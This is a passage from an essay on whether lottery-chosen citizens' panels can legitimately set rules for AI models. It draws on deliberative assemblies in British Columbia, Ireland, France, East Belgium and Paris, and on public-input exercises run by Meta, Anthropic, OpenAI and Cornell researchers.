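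Condorcet's jury theorem, proved in 1785, gives a reason to think a panel's majority might be correct when its members choose between two answers and each is somewhat more likely than not to be right. Estlund gives the example of 1,000 people who each have a 51 percent chance of being right. He calls their majority almost certain to be correct, but the chance is only about 73 percent, and for a panel of 100 it is about 54 percent. Estlund doesn't rely on the theorem. Political questions often have more than two possible answers, and people who share a prejudice can easily do worse than chance. So could a panel whose members all heard the same slanted briefing.

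A trial jury also works inside a public system. Legislators wrote the law it applies, a court summoned it, and another court can hear an appeal. Twelve neighbors who heard the same evidence in a private home might reach the same verdict, but their verdict would not give anyone the right to jail the defendant. However good its procedure, a company's panel is more like the neighbors than the jury. Its advice can help justify a rule's content, but the right to impose the rule has to come from whoever adopts it.

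### Better than a company deciding alone?

Whoever adopts the persuasion rule may have doubtful standing too. Legislators have a stake in it, and at present OpenAI decides it without a public vote. This allows a more modest, comparative argument for the panel. A model has to respond somehow when the volunteer asks for her letter, so some rule will apply. A panel that has heard both sides has a stronger claim to choose that rule than OpenAI's staff, even if its own claim is weak. Estlund's theory is partly comparative as well, since he claims only that democracy is the most accurate of the procedures that every qualified point of view could accept.

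The comparison works well when a company binds itself, because the company gives up only its own discretion. The volunteer might prefer OpenAI's wording to the panel's, but she couldn't complain that the panel had less right than OpenAI to choose the wording.

But this comparison shows only which of the two has the better claim to authority, and that claim may still be too weak to justify a binding rule. If two strangers both claim the right to referee a match, the players have reason to prefer the fairer one but may still refuse both. When a law binds every developer, the alternatives also include an act of parliament, a referendum, or letting companies keep different rules, and a panel's claim looks much weaker than that of a parliament or a referendum. A competitor could fairly object that the weakness of OpenAI's claim gives nobody the right to govern the competitor's models.

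OpenAI also has the advantage of still existing after a panel disbands. Regulators can question its executives, and customers can leave. A disbanded panel can't answer for a rule that works badly, and the company could use the panel to deflect criticism. A company that relies on this argument should therefore remain accountable for the rule after adopting it. The argument also fails if the company chose the question, the options and the witnesses, because the panel's claim to legitimacy would then be little better than the company's.

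### Do people outside a panel accept its decisions?

Researchers have tested whether people want panels to decide and whether people more readily accept a decision they oppose when a panel is involved. None of the experiments described here was about AI rules.

Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger surveyed 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland for *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (2024). After a short video and written arguments, each respondent compared five pairs of imaginary panels whose features varied at random, including their size, how members joined, the subject, and what happened to the result. Respondents were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose a panel that made binding decisions than one that advised elected officials. They chose panels whose recommendations went to a referendum about as often as those that advised officials.

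Respondents were slightly less likely, by about 4 percentage points, to choose a panel if its decisions were binding. That figure is not the share of people who object to binding power. Respondents also preferred larger panels, random selection and clear majorities. These preferences make statistical sense, because a narrow majority on a small panel could easily change with a different random draw. Respondents were also 5.7 percentage points more likely to choose a panel that mixed politicians with citizens than one of citizens alone. For the persuasion rule, following that preference would bring back politicians, who have a conflict of interest.

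Between 40 and 50 percent of respondents in each country had never heard of such panels, so some of the reluctance may come from unfamiliarity. People who had taken part in one, about 4 percent of the sample, were more open to binding decisions, but because people choose whether to take part, the comparison can't show that experience caused the difference. People who trusted other citizens to make political decisions were also more open. Goldberg and colleagues found that even these groups did not really favor binding decisions.

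Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, tested whether involving a citizens' assembly makes people more willing to accept decisions they disagree with. They asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether the government should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, then described an imaginary decision that went against each respondent's answer. The description randomly varied whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision, and whether a citizens' assembly had advised for it, advised against it or played no part. Respondents rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the result from 0 to 10. The averages below are derived from the published regressions and exclude cases in which the decision went against the assembly's advice, where most of the benefit of involving an assembly disappeared.

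| How the losing decision was made | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament alone | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament, following an assembly | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum alone | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum, agreeing with an assembly | 6.9 | 7.1 |

Averaged across decisions by parliament and by referendum, an assembly whose advice prevailed raised perceived fairness by 0.96 points, or 37 percent of a standard deviation, and acceptance by 0.58 points, or 22 percent. A referendum raised them more, by about 1.5 and 1.2 points. The effects of both the assembly and the referendum came from people with low trust in politicians. The experiment took place in Ireland, where assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage were prominent, so the results might be weaker elsewhere. The assembly only advised, so the results support consulting a panel but don't show how losers would react if the panel itself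 had decided.

Evidence from the United States is less encouraging. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (Már and Gastil, 2021) reports survey experiments in three states on the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel studies a ballot measure and advises voters. On average, respondents were uncertain about the panels or leaned toward distrust. Trust was higher among people of color than among white people, and among poorer and younger people than among richer and older ones. Explaining how the panels worked didn't make respondents see them as more legitimate.

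Panel members may find it easier to accept a decision they opposed. The National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* summarizes research on an assembly of about 100 people in June 2023, in which even members on the losing side embraced the outcome. But they had taken part in the discussion, and the volunteer wouldn't have.

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to give people some of that experience without a panel. For *AI and Collective Decisions*, they recruited 181 American workers through an online platform and asked them to vote on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage. They randomly assigned whether participants first gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system, and whether they could explore a display of other people's predicted views and recorded experiences. All participants then learned that every decision had gone against them.

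The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the decision was reached by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by only 0.34 (90 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). These figures are for people who had not given an interview. For those who had, the regression implies a gain in trust of about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees may have felt more invested and reacted worse to losing. If so, asking people for more of their time could make a loss harder to accept, though the sample is too small to be confident of that.

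### Acceptance is not yet legitimacy

These experiments measure perceived legitimacy, which matters because the persuasion rule is easy to evade. Surveys can also reveal reasonable objections that a panel's designers missed. But people's reactions don't reliably show whether a procedure deserves acceptance.

A better procedure sometimes lowers trust. One result in Már and Gastil's research suggests that people trusted a panel less when they knew it had heard balanced testimony from both sides, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library. A panel on the persuasion rule should hear both sides even if that makes people trust it less. People also put up with decisions for reasons unrelated to fairness. One participant in the 2026 experiment described being a rule follower who goes along with a decision when there is no choice.

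The same experiment shows that trust can rise without a real decision behind it. The outcomes were simulated, and the researchers chose which profiles each person saw so that the average view would match the result on screen. Some participants suspected that the percentages were not real. The profiles were genuine, as one participant concluded after hearing their own recording among them, but the researchers' selection created the majority. Supporters and opponents of the $30 minimum wage each saw a crowd that disagreed with them. The display increased trust overall, although the two crowds could not both have represented the public.

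## Lottery panels joined to parliaments and referendums

A lottery panel cannot impose a rule on its own, so governments that wanted panels to affect the law have connected them to voters or elected bodies. British Columbia and Ireland followed their panels with referendums. France's president promised to pass on his panel's proposals unaltered. The parliament of German-speaking Belgium must respond publicly to its panels, and Paris lets its panel draft measures for the city council. These panels differ in who set their task, who answers to voters for the result, and when others could overrule them.

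| Place | Who authorized the panel | Who answers to voters | When others could overrule the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Government, with the opposition's agreement | Legislators, for the referendum's rules | In the referendum |
| Ireland | Parliament | Government, for the amendment's wording | In committee, when the government wrote the amendment, and in the referendum |
| France | President | President and members of parliament | When the president and ministers chose what to pass on, and in parliament |
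| East Belgium | Regional parliament, by decree | Members of that parliament | On each recommendation, with published reasons |
| Paris | City council | City councillors | During drafting, before the proposal reached the council, and in the council's vote |

### British Columbia: the panel's own proposal on the ballot

In 2003 the government of British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly to propose an electoral system and committed to holding a referendum on the proposal. According to ParticipateDB's *British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform*, the assembly's 160 members were chosen by lot from across the province and met roughly every other weekend for a year. They also held fifty public hearings, where 383 people spoke, and received 1,603 written submissions.

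The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform compared two possible replacements for the province's voting system, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins its only seat. Members preferred the single transferable vote by 123 to 31. Under that system, voters rank candidates in districts with several seats, so each party's share of seats roughly matches its support. On 24 October 2004, the members voted 142 to 11 against keeping the existing system, then 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote to the public. The assembly's final report, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), opens with a letter to the attorney general and "the people of British Columbia".

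In May 2005, 57.69 percent of voters supported the change (*Large majority of B.C. residents vote against proportional representation in referendum*, The Georgia Straight). But the law required 60 percent of valid votes, along with majorities in at least 60 percent of districts, so the proposal failed. In a second referendum in 2009, 60.91 percent voted to keep the old system. Voters rejected proportional representation again in 2018, although the premier and the Green leader campaigned for it.

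About 95 percent of the voting members supported the proposal in 2004, compared with 58 percent of the public seven months later. Lafont worries about this kind of gap. A year of study may have changed the members' minds, or people who volunteer to spend their weekends on voting systems may have been keener on reform to begin with. Either way, a binding panel would have imposed a system that 42 percent of voters opposed, on the authority of a near-unanimous vote that greatly overstated public support. The referendum prevented this without giving politicians a chance to rewrite the proposal first.

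The 60 percent threshold is harder to defend, because the legislators who set it had all won their seats under the system it protected. They gave up control of the proposal but still decided how much support it needed. Many people would nonetheless want more than a bare majority to change an electoral system, because the winners of one vote could otherwise rewrite the rules for the next.

### Ireland: politicians between the panel and the voters

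Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, so voters have the final say on any amendment that a panel suggests. The panel makes recommendations but doesn't write the amendment. An all-party parliamentary committee considers the recommendations and reports to the government, which decides what to propose. In *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, the legal scholar Seána Glennon (2024) compares how this worked on abortion and on gender equality, and finds that the two processes looked similar on paper but went very differently.

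The Irish Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legisltate for abortion* reported in 2017 that Ireland's assembly on abortion had 99 members chosen by lot and a Supreme Court judge as chair. At the time, the constitution's Eighth Amendment made abortion almost entirely illegal. The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions* reported that 87 percent of the members voted against keeping the amendment unchanged. According to Her.ie, members voted 52 to 29 that women should be able to have an abortion without giving a reason, with six preferring not to state an opinion.

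The assembly recommended a limit of 12 weeks for such abortions. Of the 52 members who supported allowing them, only 25 chose 12 weeks, while 23 chose 22 weeks and four wanted no limit. But the 29 members who had voted against would presumably have preferred a stricter rule, so about 54 of the 81 members with a stated view would have opposed going beyond 12 weeks. The recommendation was therefore a reasonable middle position, though this is not clear from the supporters' first choices alone.

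According to Hot Press, the parliamentary committee had to report within three months of convening. The committee broadly endorsed the assembly's proposals. The government then published a legal framework and promised to enact it if the referendum passed. In 2018, 66 percent of voters supported the change.

The similarity between the assembly's 64 percent and the public's 66 percent, which Glennon calls striking, is weaker evidence than it looks because a random sample of 81 people can easily be off by ten points. The questions also differed: members voted on a particular abortion policy, while the public voted on whether to change the constitution. The assembly did not create the majority for change either. Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly reconvenes for final time* cites a poll from the month before the assembly's vote in which only 16 percent of the public wanted to keep the Eighth Amendment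 unchanged. The assembly's main contribution was probably a detailed proposal that politicians could adopt and voters could judge.

The second assembly, on gender equality, also had 99 members. It met online during the pandemic and sent 45 recommendations to parliament in June 2021. One was to replace a passage in the constitution about women's duties in the home with a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The parliamentary committee recommended similarly strong wording.

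The government proposed a weaker amendment, under which the state would "strive to support" care, and only care within families. A separate amendment extended the constitution's protection of the family beyond marriage to "other durable relationships", but the government did not spell out the phrase's legal effect. According to JURIST's *Ireland voters reject constitutional amendments aimed at changing the definition of family* (2024), this amendment too departed from the committee's recommendation. Laura Cahillane, a law professor at the University of Limerick, told JURIST that opposition parties and others had warned that the wording was confusing and that the government showed little interest in listening.

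On 8 March 2024, 67 percent of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9 percent rejected the care amendment, on a turnout of 44.4 percent. The care result was the highest No vote in any Irish referendum (McMorrow, *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family*, 2024). Both amendments failed although every party in parliament except the socially conservative Aontú had backed them (International IDEA, *Irish voters reject constitutional changes*, 2024).

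Voters never got to consider the assembly's advice, so the result doesn't show that the public rejected it. Some people voted No because they thought the amendments did too little for carers, and others because they opposed changing the constitution at all. According to VOA, the Sinn Féin leader, Mary Lou McDonald, saw "little point in having a Citizens Assembly" if the government ignored its outcome. Her party had still grudgingly backed a Yes vote.

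Glennon doesn't blame the result on the wording alone. The abortion assembly spent its time on one pressing subject, while the gender equality assembly covered subjects ranging from domestic violence to women in politics. It was also unclear what problem the 2024 amendments would solve, because the existing constitution didn't clearly stop the government from helping carers. *"No" in referendums on gender equality* adds two explanations, that the online meetings attracted too little media attention and that the government chose the date hastily.

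The Irish record therefore supports a limited answer to Lafont. A referendum stops a panel from imposing its conclusions on the public. It does much less to bring the panel's reasoning to the public, and it doesn't stop politicians from changing the proposal before the vote. Suppose a panel recommended keeping the persuasion rule with an exception for letters to elected officials, but the legislature asked voters to approve a clause saying that AI models should "strive to avoid manipulation". Neither a Yes nor a No would show what the public thought of the panel's rule.

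### France: a promise to pass proposals on

President Emmanuel Macron announced France's climate convention in April 2019, after the yellow vest protests over policies that many people considered unfair. Its 150 members had to find ways to cut emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, at a cost of €6.7 million, and produced 149 proposals. Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2020), the official report, records that 95 percent of valid votes favored the whole package. Among prominent measures, the closest vote was 60 percent in favor of lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometers per hour, according to *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations*.

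No law determined what would happen to the French climate convention's proposals. Pech and Pisani-Ferry (2020), in *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, describe Macron's commitment to submit the most fully developed proposals "sans filtre" (without filter) to a referendum or to parliament. Natura Sciences reported that in June 2020 he rejected three proposals and promised to pass on the other 146 unfiltered.

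The promise was vague about who would judge whether a proposal was finished enough, and even a president who kept it could not make parliament pass the proposal. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) calls the episode a cautionary tale of a state making a promise it couldn't keep. Ministers changed proposals before parliament could consider them. The convention had wanted to make "ecocide", or severe environmental damage, a serious crime, but the government's bill created a lesser offense. Members later gave the government 2.7 out of 10 for its treatment of their ecocide proposal.

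Estimates differ on how many of the convention's proposals were implemented. European Alternatives, a campaign group, counted 15 as effectively implemented, or about 10 percent. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20 percent of the recommendations and another 51 percent in modified form. The difference is partly because the campaigners were judging the climate law of 2021, while the later study looked at longer-term effects. Most of the disagreement is about the modified proposals. The weaker ecocide offense, for example, might count as a success for someone who cares about the general direction of policy, but not for someone who cares about what the convention actually decided.

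Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred proposals that used incentives over those that used regulation, and responded better to detailed proposals. The convention put some new ideas on the agenda, so it did more than support existing plans. But the government mostly chose what it found easiest to accept, which the promise was supposed to prevent.

The promise was hard to enforce. In May 2021 the member of parliament Paula Forteza put a written question to the environment minister, on behalf of a citizen, about the "without filter" pledge. The official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC* (2021), shows that the question was renewed in January 2022 and withdrawn that June, when the parliamentary term ended. Voters re-elected Macron in between, but the election was also about pensions, the war in Ukraine and much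 else, so the result is weak evidence of whether they forgave him over the pledge. A company that promised to adopt a panel's version of the persuasion rule would face even less pressure, because no member of parliament could formally question its chief executive.

### East Belgium: a duty to reply

The German-speaking region of Belgium sets out in law how its parliament follows up on lottery panels' recommendations. In February 2019, the parliament created a permanent council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former panel members. The council picks subjects, convenes a new lottery panel for each and monitors what politicians do with the recommendations. According to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), the recommendations are not binding, but parliament must debate them twice within a year of the panel's report.

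The panel first discusses its recommendations with a parliamentary committee at an open meeting. The committee and the responsible minister must then give a reasoned opinion on each one. Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues (2024), in *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, describe this as a choice between implementing a recommendation and formally justifying a refusal. Clarenne, in *The German-language citizens' dialogue from a legal perspective*, notes that the decree gives panels new procedural rights over parliament but no power to decide, and that its constitutional basis is uncertain.

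The first two panels covered care and inclusive education. Gebauer and colleagues classified the official response to 44 of the panels' recommendations. The results look much like those in France, where the government had no such duty.

| Official response | East Belgium, first two panels | France |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted or implemented unchanged | 18% | 20% |
| Accepted or implemented in modified form | 41% | 51% |
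| Neither | 41% | 29% |

The comparison is rough, because the two research teams used different categories and half of the East Belgian "neither" group were measures that politicians said already existed. National climate policy is also harder to change than training for carers. Still, these figures give no evidence that a duty to reply makes politicians accept many more recommendations. Most of the East Belgian modifications were major, and some reversed the purpose of the recommendation. The panel on care wanted several linked training routes for nurses that students could move between. The authorities feared that this would lower standards, and instead offered easier entry for students who already had a lower care qualification.

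Later panels did better by some measures. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four panels, in whole or modified form. The results included scholarships for student nurses, relatives' councils in care homes and an advisory board for people with disabilities. Some of these measures might have happened anyway, since Gebauer and colleagues found that politicians often accepted a recommendation in full when it matched reforms already under way.

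A ban on smartphones in schools is a recent example that is easier to credit to the panels. In 2022 one panel proposed a partial ban, a later group argued for a total ban, and the total ban took effect in 2025, according to Carnegie UK. This example also partly answers the criticism that panels disband while politics goes on, because the institution outlasted the first panel and could return to the subject.

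The duty probably matters more for how politicians refuse. During the follow-up on care, some council members met an official about training that combines school with paid work. They found the official "ill-prepared and unwilling to openly engage", and resigned from the council. At the final hearing, politicians accused them of giving up. Afterward, politicians invited the council to committee meetings more often. They refused nearly a third of the second panel's recommendations, but Gebauer and colleagues saw no serious discontent over them. Explaining a refusal face to face seems to have helped, at least with the people who were there.

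Both sides also learned what to expect. José Grommes, a member of the regional parliament, told colleagues that the process was no "Wunschkonzert" (a concert where the audience picks the songs), the local broadcaster BRF reported. Panels now explain the reasoning behind their recommendations, so that lawmakers can act on an idea even if they can't use the wording. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) presents this as an improvement. It probably is, but it also gives politicians more room to decide what the panel meant.

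The sixth panel submitted its recommendations on teaching emotional skills in November 2024, and *Ausschuss IV* of the Parliament of the German-speaking Community dates the final vote to 30 March 2026, more than sixteen months later. OpenAI changed its Model Spec at least five times in a shorter period. If an official answer on the persuasion rule took as long, the text it addressed might no longer exist.

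### Paris: a panel that drafts the measure

Paris created its permanent assembly by a council decision in October 2021, based on the East Belgian model. For the first group, the city picked 10,000 people at random from about 1.35 million on the electoral roll, then assembled 100 members from those who were interested. Mehr Demokratie's *Paris* explains that the assembly's proposals can enter the city council through the member of the city executive responsible for participation. The city says the council adopted everything the first group submitted, one draft resolution and four *vœux* (motions that express the council's wishes).

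The second group went further and wrote a bill on homelessness. Its working group began with 43 recommendations and spent the final stage reviewing them with officials to learn what was possible and how soon. DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law* describes long and occasionally tense discussions about what to merge or drop, which left twenty measures. The full assembly approved the bill unanimously, two members presented it to the council, and the council adopted it in July 2024. Chwalisz, in *From Recommendations to Implementation*, calls this the first time a major political body had directly passed legislation written by a citizens' assembly. She founded DemocracyNext, which promotes such assemblies. The bill became a city act, which has a much narrower reach than a national law.

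Politicians in East Belgium change a panel's recommendations after the panel has finished. In Paris the members took part in the changes and voted on the result, so the council adopted a text they still recognized as their own. This is an advantage, but it also means the published record shows less disagreement. If an official says a measure is impossible within the city's powers or budget, members may have no independent way to check. For the persuasion rule, a company's engineers could tell a panel that no one can train a model to recognize letters to elected officials. The panel might then vote unanimously to remove the exception, even if the engineers were wrong.

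The perfect record of the first group is also weak evidence of how freely the council decides. A member of the city's own executive brings the proposals to it, and the drafting stage removes measures that officials consider unworkable, so most of the reasons for refusing are gone before councillors vote. The Conseil de Paris' *Vœu relatif à la lutte contre la solitude* (2025), a motion on loneliness, is labelled as an executive motion presented in the assembly's name.

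An adopted motion can still lead to more concrete action. The council passed the assembly's motion on garden streets in July 2024 and included it in the city's biodiversity plan for 2025 to 2030, according to a follow-up booklet by Ville de Paris (2025). Residents can use such booklets to check what happened to the assembly's proposals. They can also vote against the councillors, who are responsible for the measures they adopted. The council that Parisians elected in 2026 could repeal the homelessness bill, or the 2021 decision that created the assembly.

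### When politicians choose the question

Elected politicians chose the subjects of the panels in British Columbia, Ireland and France. That is not necessarily a problem, since someone has to decide which subjects justify the expense, and voters can remove politicians who choose badly. In British Columbia, the politicians chose a subject in which they had a personal stake. In Ireland and France, governments made the more damaging choices after the panels reported, when they decided which version of each panel's answer would go forward.

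A panel system can also let citizens choose the subjects, as East Belgium did at first. Anyone could suggest a subject with 100 signatures, but the region's organizers found that suggestions rarely got that many. Parliament removed the requirement and gave itself a larger role in choosing subjects. Pesch reports for BRF that the parliament's presidium can now propose subjects, and that the citizens' council chooses among three suggestions. Velghe and colleagues describe the change as requiring at least one subject from the presidium, where all the party groups are represented. They see a benefit in getting citizens' advice before politicians act, and recommend watching how much control parliament gains.

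This matters for the persuasion rule because legislators may prefer never to ask a panel about it. If 100 signatures were hard to find for local subjects such as schools and housing, the public seems unlikely to demand a panel on AI models' political letters without help from an organized group. The political parties and campaign firms with an interest in the rule would be among the best organized. Keeping politicians from controlling the agenda could therefore leave that control to other groups with a stake in the rule.

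The British Columbian arrangement looks the strongest of the five for a rule in which legislators have a stake. The government committed to a referendum before it knew what the panel would propose, and the panel's own proposal went to the voters. A country could do the same with the persuasion rule for messages sent to its own electorate. But it could hardly hold a referendum every time a developer revised its text, so voters would have to approve a principle and leave the details to someone else. Legislators would also still set the threshold for passage. If a majority supported the panel's rule but fell short of that threshold, as happened in British Columbia in 2005, the company's existing rule would stay in force.

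## What AI companies have asked the public, and what they did with the answers

AI companies can set up public panels without waiting for a parliament to do it. Since 2022, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked at least a thousand people how their products should behave. None of them combined a lottery, real deliberation and a promise to act on the result. The table also includes a university experiment that used a lottery to decide whose preferences would train a model.

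| Exercise | Participants | Chosen by lot? | Did they deliberate? | Did the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on harassment in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 in 32 countries | Random samples, in Stanford's usual method | Yes, in small online groups | No |
| Meta's two forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 each time | Random samples, in Stanford's usual method | Yes | No |
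| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | No, a survey company recruited them | No, they voted on written statements | No |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams | No, OpenAI picked them from applicants | Each team designed its own process | No |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | No | No, they ranked answers alone | No |
| Cornell training experiment, 2026 | 145 people who had already rated chatbot answers | Yes, from a pool of 1,394 | No | No |

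### Meta's online forums

Meta came closest to holding lottery panels. According to Landemore, it worked on the 2022 forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, the home of deliberative polling, and the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government. The later forums covered questions such as how open chatbots should be with users, how they should handle cultural differences and how long companies should keep people's data.

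The 2022 forum had about 200 people per country on average. A random sample of that size estimates national opinion to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to show large differences between countries. A forum like this could help with the persuasion rule by showing whether people in different countries want different limits on political messages. But a deliberative poll produces percentages rather than recommendations, so a company can take note of the result without having to accept or refuse anything.

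Landemore credits Meta with proving that public deliberation can work on a large scale. She also describes Meta's forums as one-off pilots that measured sentiment, and names no company rule that changed because of them.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that experiments with public input into technology, invited Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they used the survey company PureSpectrum to recruit 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. PureSpectrum's tools did not let them balance the sample by race.

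Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the same exercise, explains that two screening questions had already limited participation to people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In trials without this screening, people were confused and sent in off-topic statements. Screening leaves out people who know little about AI, although they too may receive political letters that a model wrote. A lottery panel instead teaches its members about the subject.

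Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, or on all of them if there were fewer. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They heard no experts and could not argue with one another, so the process was closer to a survey in which people could write some of the questions, though Anthropic calls it online deliberation.

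### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements using criteria agreed with Anthropic and cut them to 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, but also statements it considered irrelevant or technically impossible. The researchers left out a proposal that AI should report illegal activity because the model had no way to do it. A model that can send email could now report it, and whether it should is a difficult question about values.

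Polis then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of support:

score = (share of group A that agreed) × (share of group B that agreed)

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to get into the constitution. If 95 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B agreed with a statement, it would score 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67, and fail. About 86 percent of all participants would have supported it, because group A was nearly twice as large as group B. The formula protected the smaller group from being outvoted, since no statement could pass with less than about 72 percent support in either group.

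The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and set that threshold to keep the 95 highest-scoring public statements, because they thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length. The length of Anthropic's constitution therefore determined how many public statements they kept. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions for training, which left 75 principles.

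This method works well for finding what people agree on, but it discards what divides them. A statement putting the common good ahead of individual rights failed for lack of consensus between the groups, and so did one putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The persuasion rule involves a similar conflict, between the volunteer's freedom and the interests of John and other voters. None of the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* mentions elections, campaigns or political messages. Several could apply to the volunteer's letter, including being as helpful to the user as possible, respecting human autonomy and being as unbiased as possible, but they lead to different answers. Huang and colleagues did not ask participants how to weigh the principles against each other and left such trade-offs to the model.

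### What the public's principles changed

About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and the needs of disabled people, and it more often described good behavior than prohibited bad behavior.

The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on a general knowledge test (72.3 percent with the public constitution, 72.4 with Anthropic's) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out information needed to answer it.

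Landemore treats the bias result as evidence that public input can make a model better, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic describes the difference as small and the researchers compared only one model of each kind. They also didn't measure how faithfully either model followed its constitution. The researchers trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic thinks was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts.

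On political opinion surveys, the model with the public constitution also gave answers that were two to three percentage points less like Americans' own than the other model's, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which fits the public's preference for impartiality. People who want a neutral model might welcome the difference.

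In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project called the exercise a success and hoped developers would build similar processes into their main models. Anthropic adopted very little from the exercise. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding one of its principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for its products. Anthropic's much longer constitution of January 2026 did not come from a public process.

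Part of the explanation may be technical, since the researchers found this kind of training harder than they expected and doubted they could have done it without the method's inventors. But writing the 2026 text did not require anyone outside the company to train a model, and by then Anthropic had shown that it could reach far more people than it had in 2023. Landemore reports that in one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. It could have asked them about a draft of the constitution in the same way.

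### Training a model on a balanced panel's ratings

Cornell researchers have since tested whether a model fits the 75 public principles better when it is trained on ratings from people chosen by lottery (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*). They started with 1,394 people who had already rated chatbot answers for a public dataset. Using Leximin, the selection method developed for citizens' assemblies, they drew 145 who roughly matched US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion.

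The researchers then trained copies of Meta's Llama models on different sets of ratings. One copy was trained on only the panel's ratings, another on everyone's, and a third on everyone's ratings weighted by each person's chance of being drawn for the panel. Finally, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rank the copies' answers to 3,000 questions by how well the answers fit the public principles.

On the largest Llama model tested, answers from the copy trained on the panel's ratings beat answers from the copy trained on everyone's ratings 62 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Answers from the copy trained on weighted ratings beat that same copy's answers only 52 percent of the time. Both differences are statistically reliable, and the advantage of using a panel grew with model size.

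Demographic balance can't easily explain the size of the first gap. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting the ratings gives the same training objective, on average, as drawing a panel, so if balance were the main cause, the two copies should have done about equally well. The panel copy may have benefited from a lucky draw, since the main experiment used only one panel, or from repeated training on a tenth of the data. To check part of this, the researchers trained the panel copy for fewer steps, and its lead over another comparison copy shrank only slightly. The 52 percent result is probably the safer estimate of what balance adds, though the copy in that comparison also differed from its opponent by giving less weight to people who had rated many answers.

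The panel was also an odd stand-in for the American public, since only 56 of its 145 members had taken part from the United States. Its members never met or heard evidence, and they could not have known they were on a panel, because the researchers reused old ratings. The lottery produced no written rule, so if a model trained this way refused to write the volunteer's letter, nobody could show her the rule it was following or the reasons for it. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic balance is not a complete notion of democratic legitimacy.

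### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI began by funding outside teams to prototype ways of asking the public about AI. Its Democratic Inputs to AI program chose ten from nearly 1,000 applicants in 2023. Landemore, who advised the program, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. The program led OpenAI to create a Collective Alignment team. OODA Loop reported that the team would collect public input on how models behave and "encode" it into OpenAI's products.

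OpenAI also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023 to rank the AI risks that most concerned Americans. The project's *Alignment Assemblies* said the results would "inform" how companies test and release models, which doesn't commit anyone to a particular decision. By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behavior and proposed rules. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reported that the participants weren't yet representative, but that the pilots had influenced some changes.

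For its collective alignment study of August 2025, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot rather than the Model Spec itself, ranked four answers OpenAI had prepared for each request, and explained the ranking.

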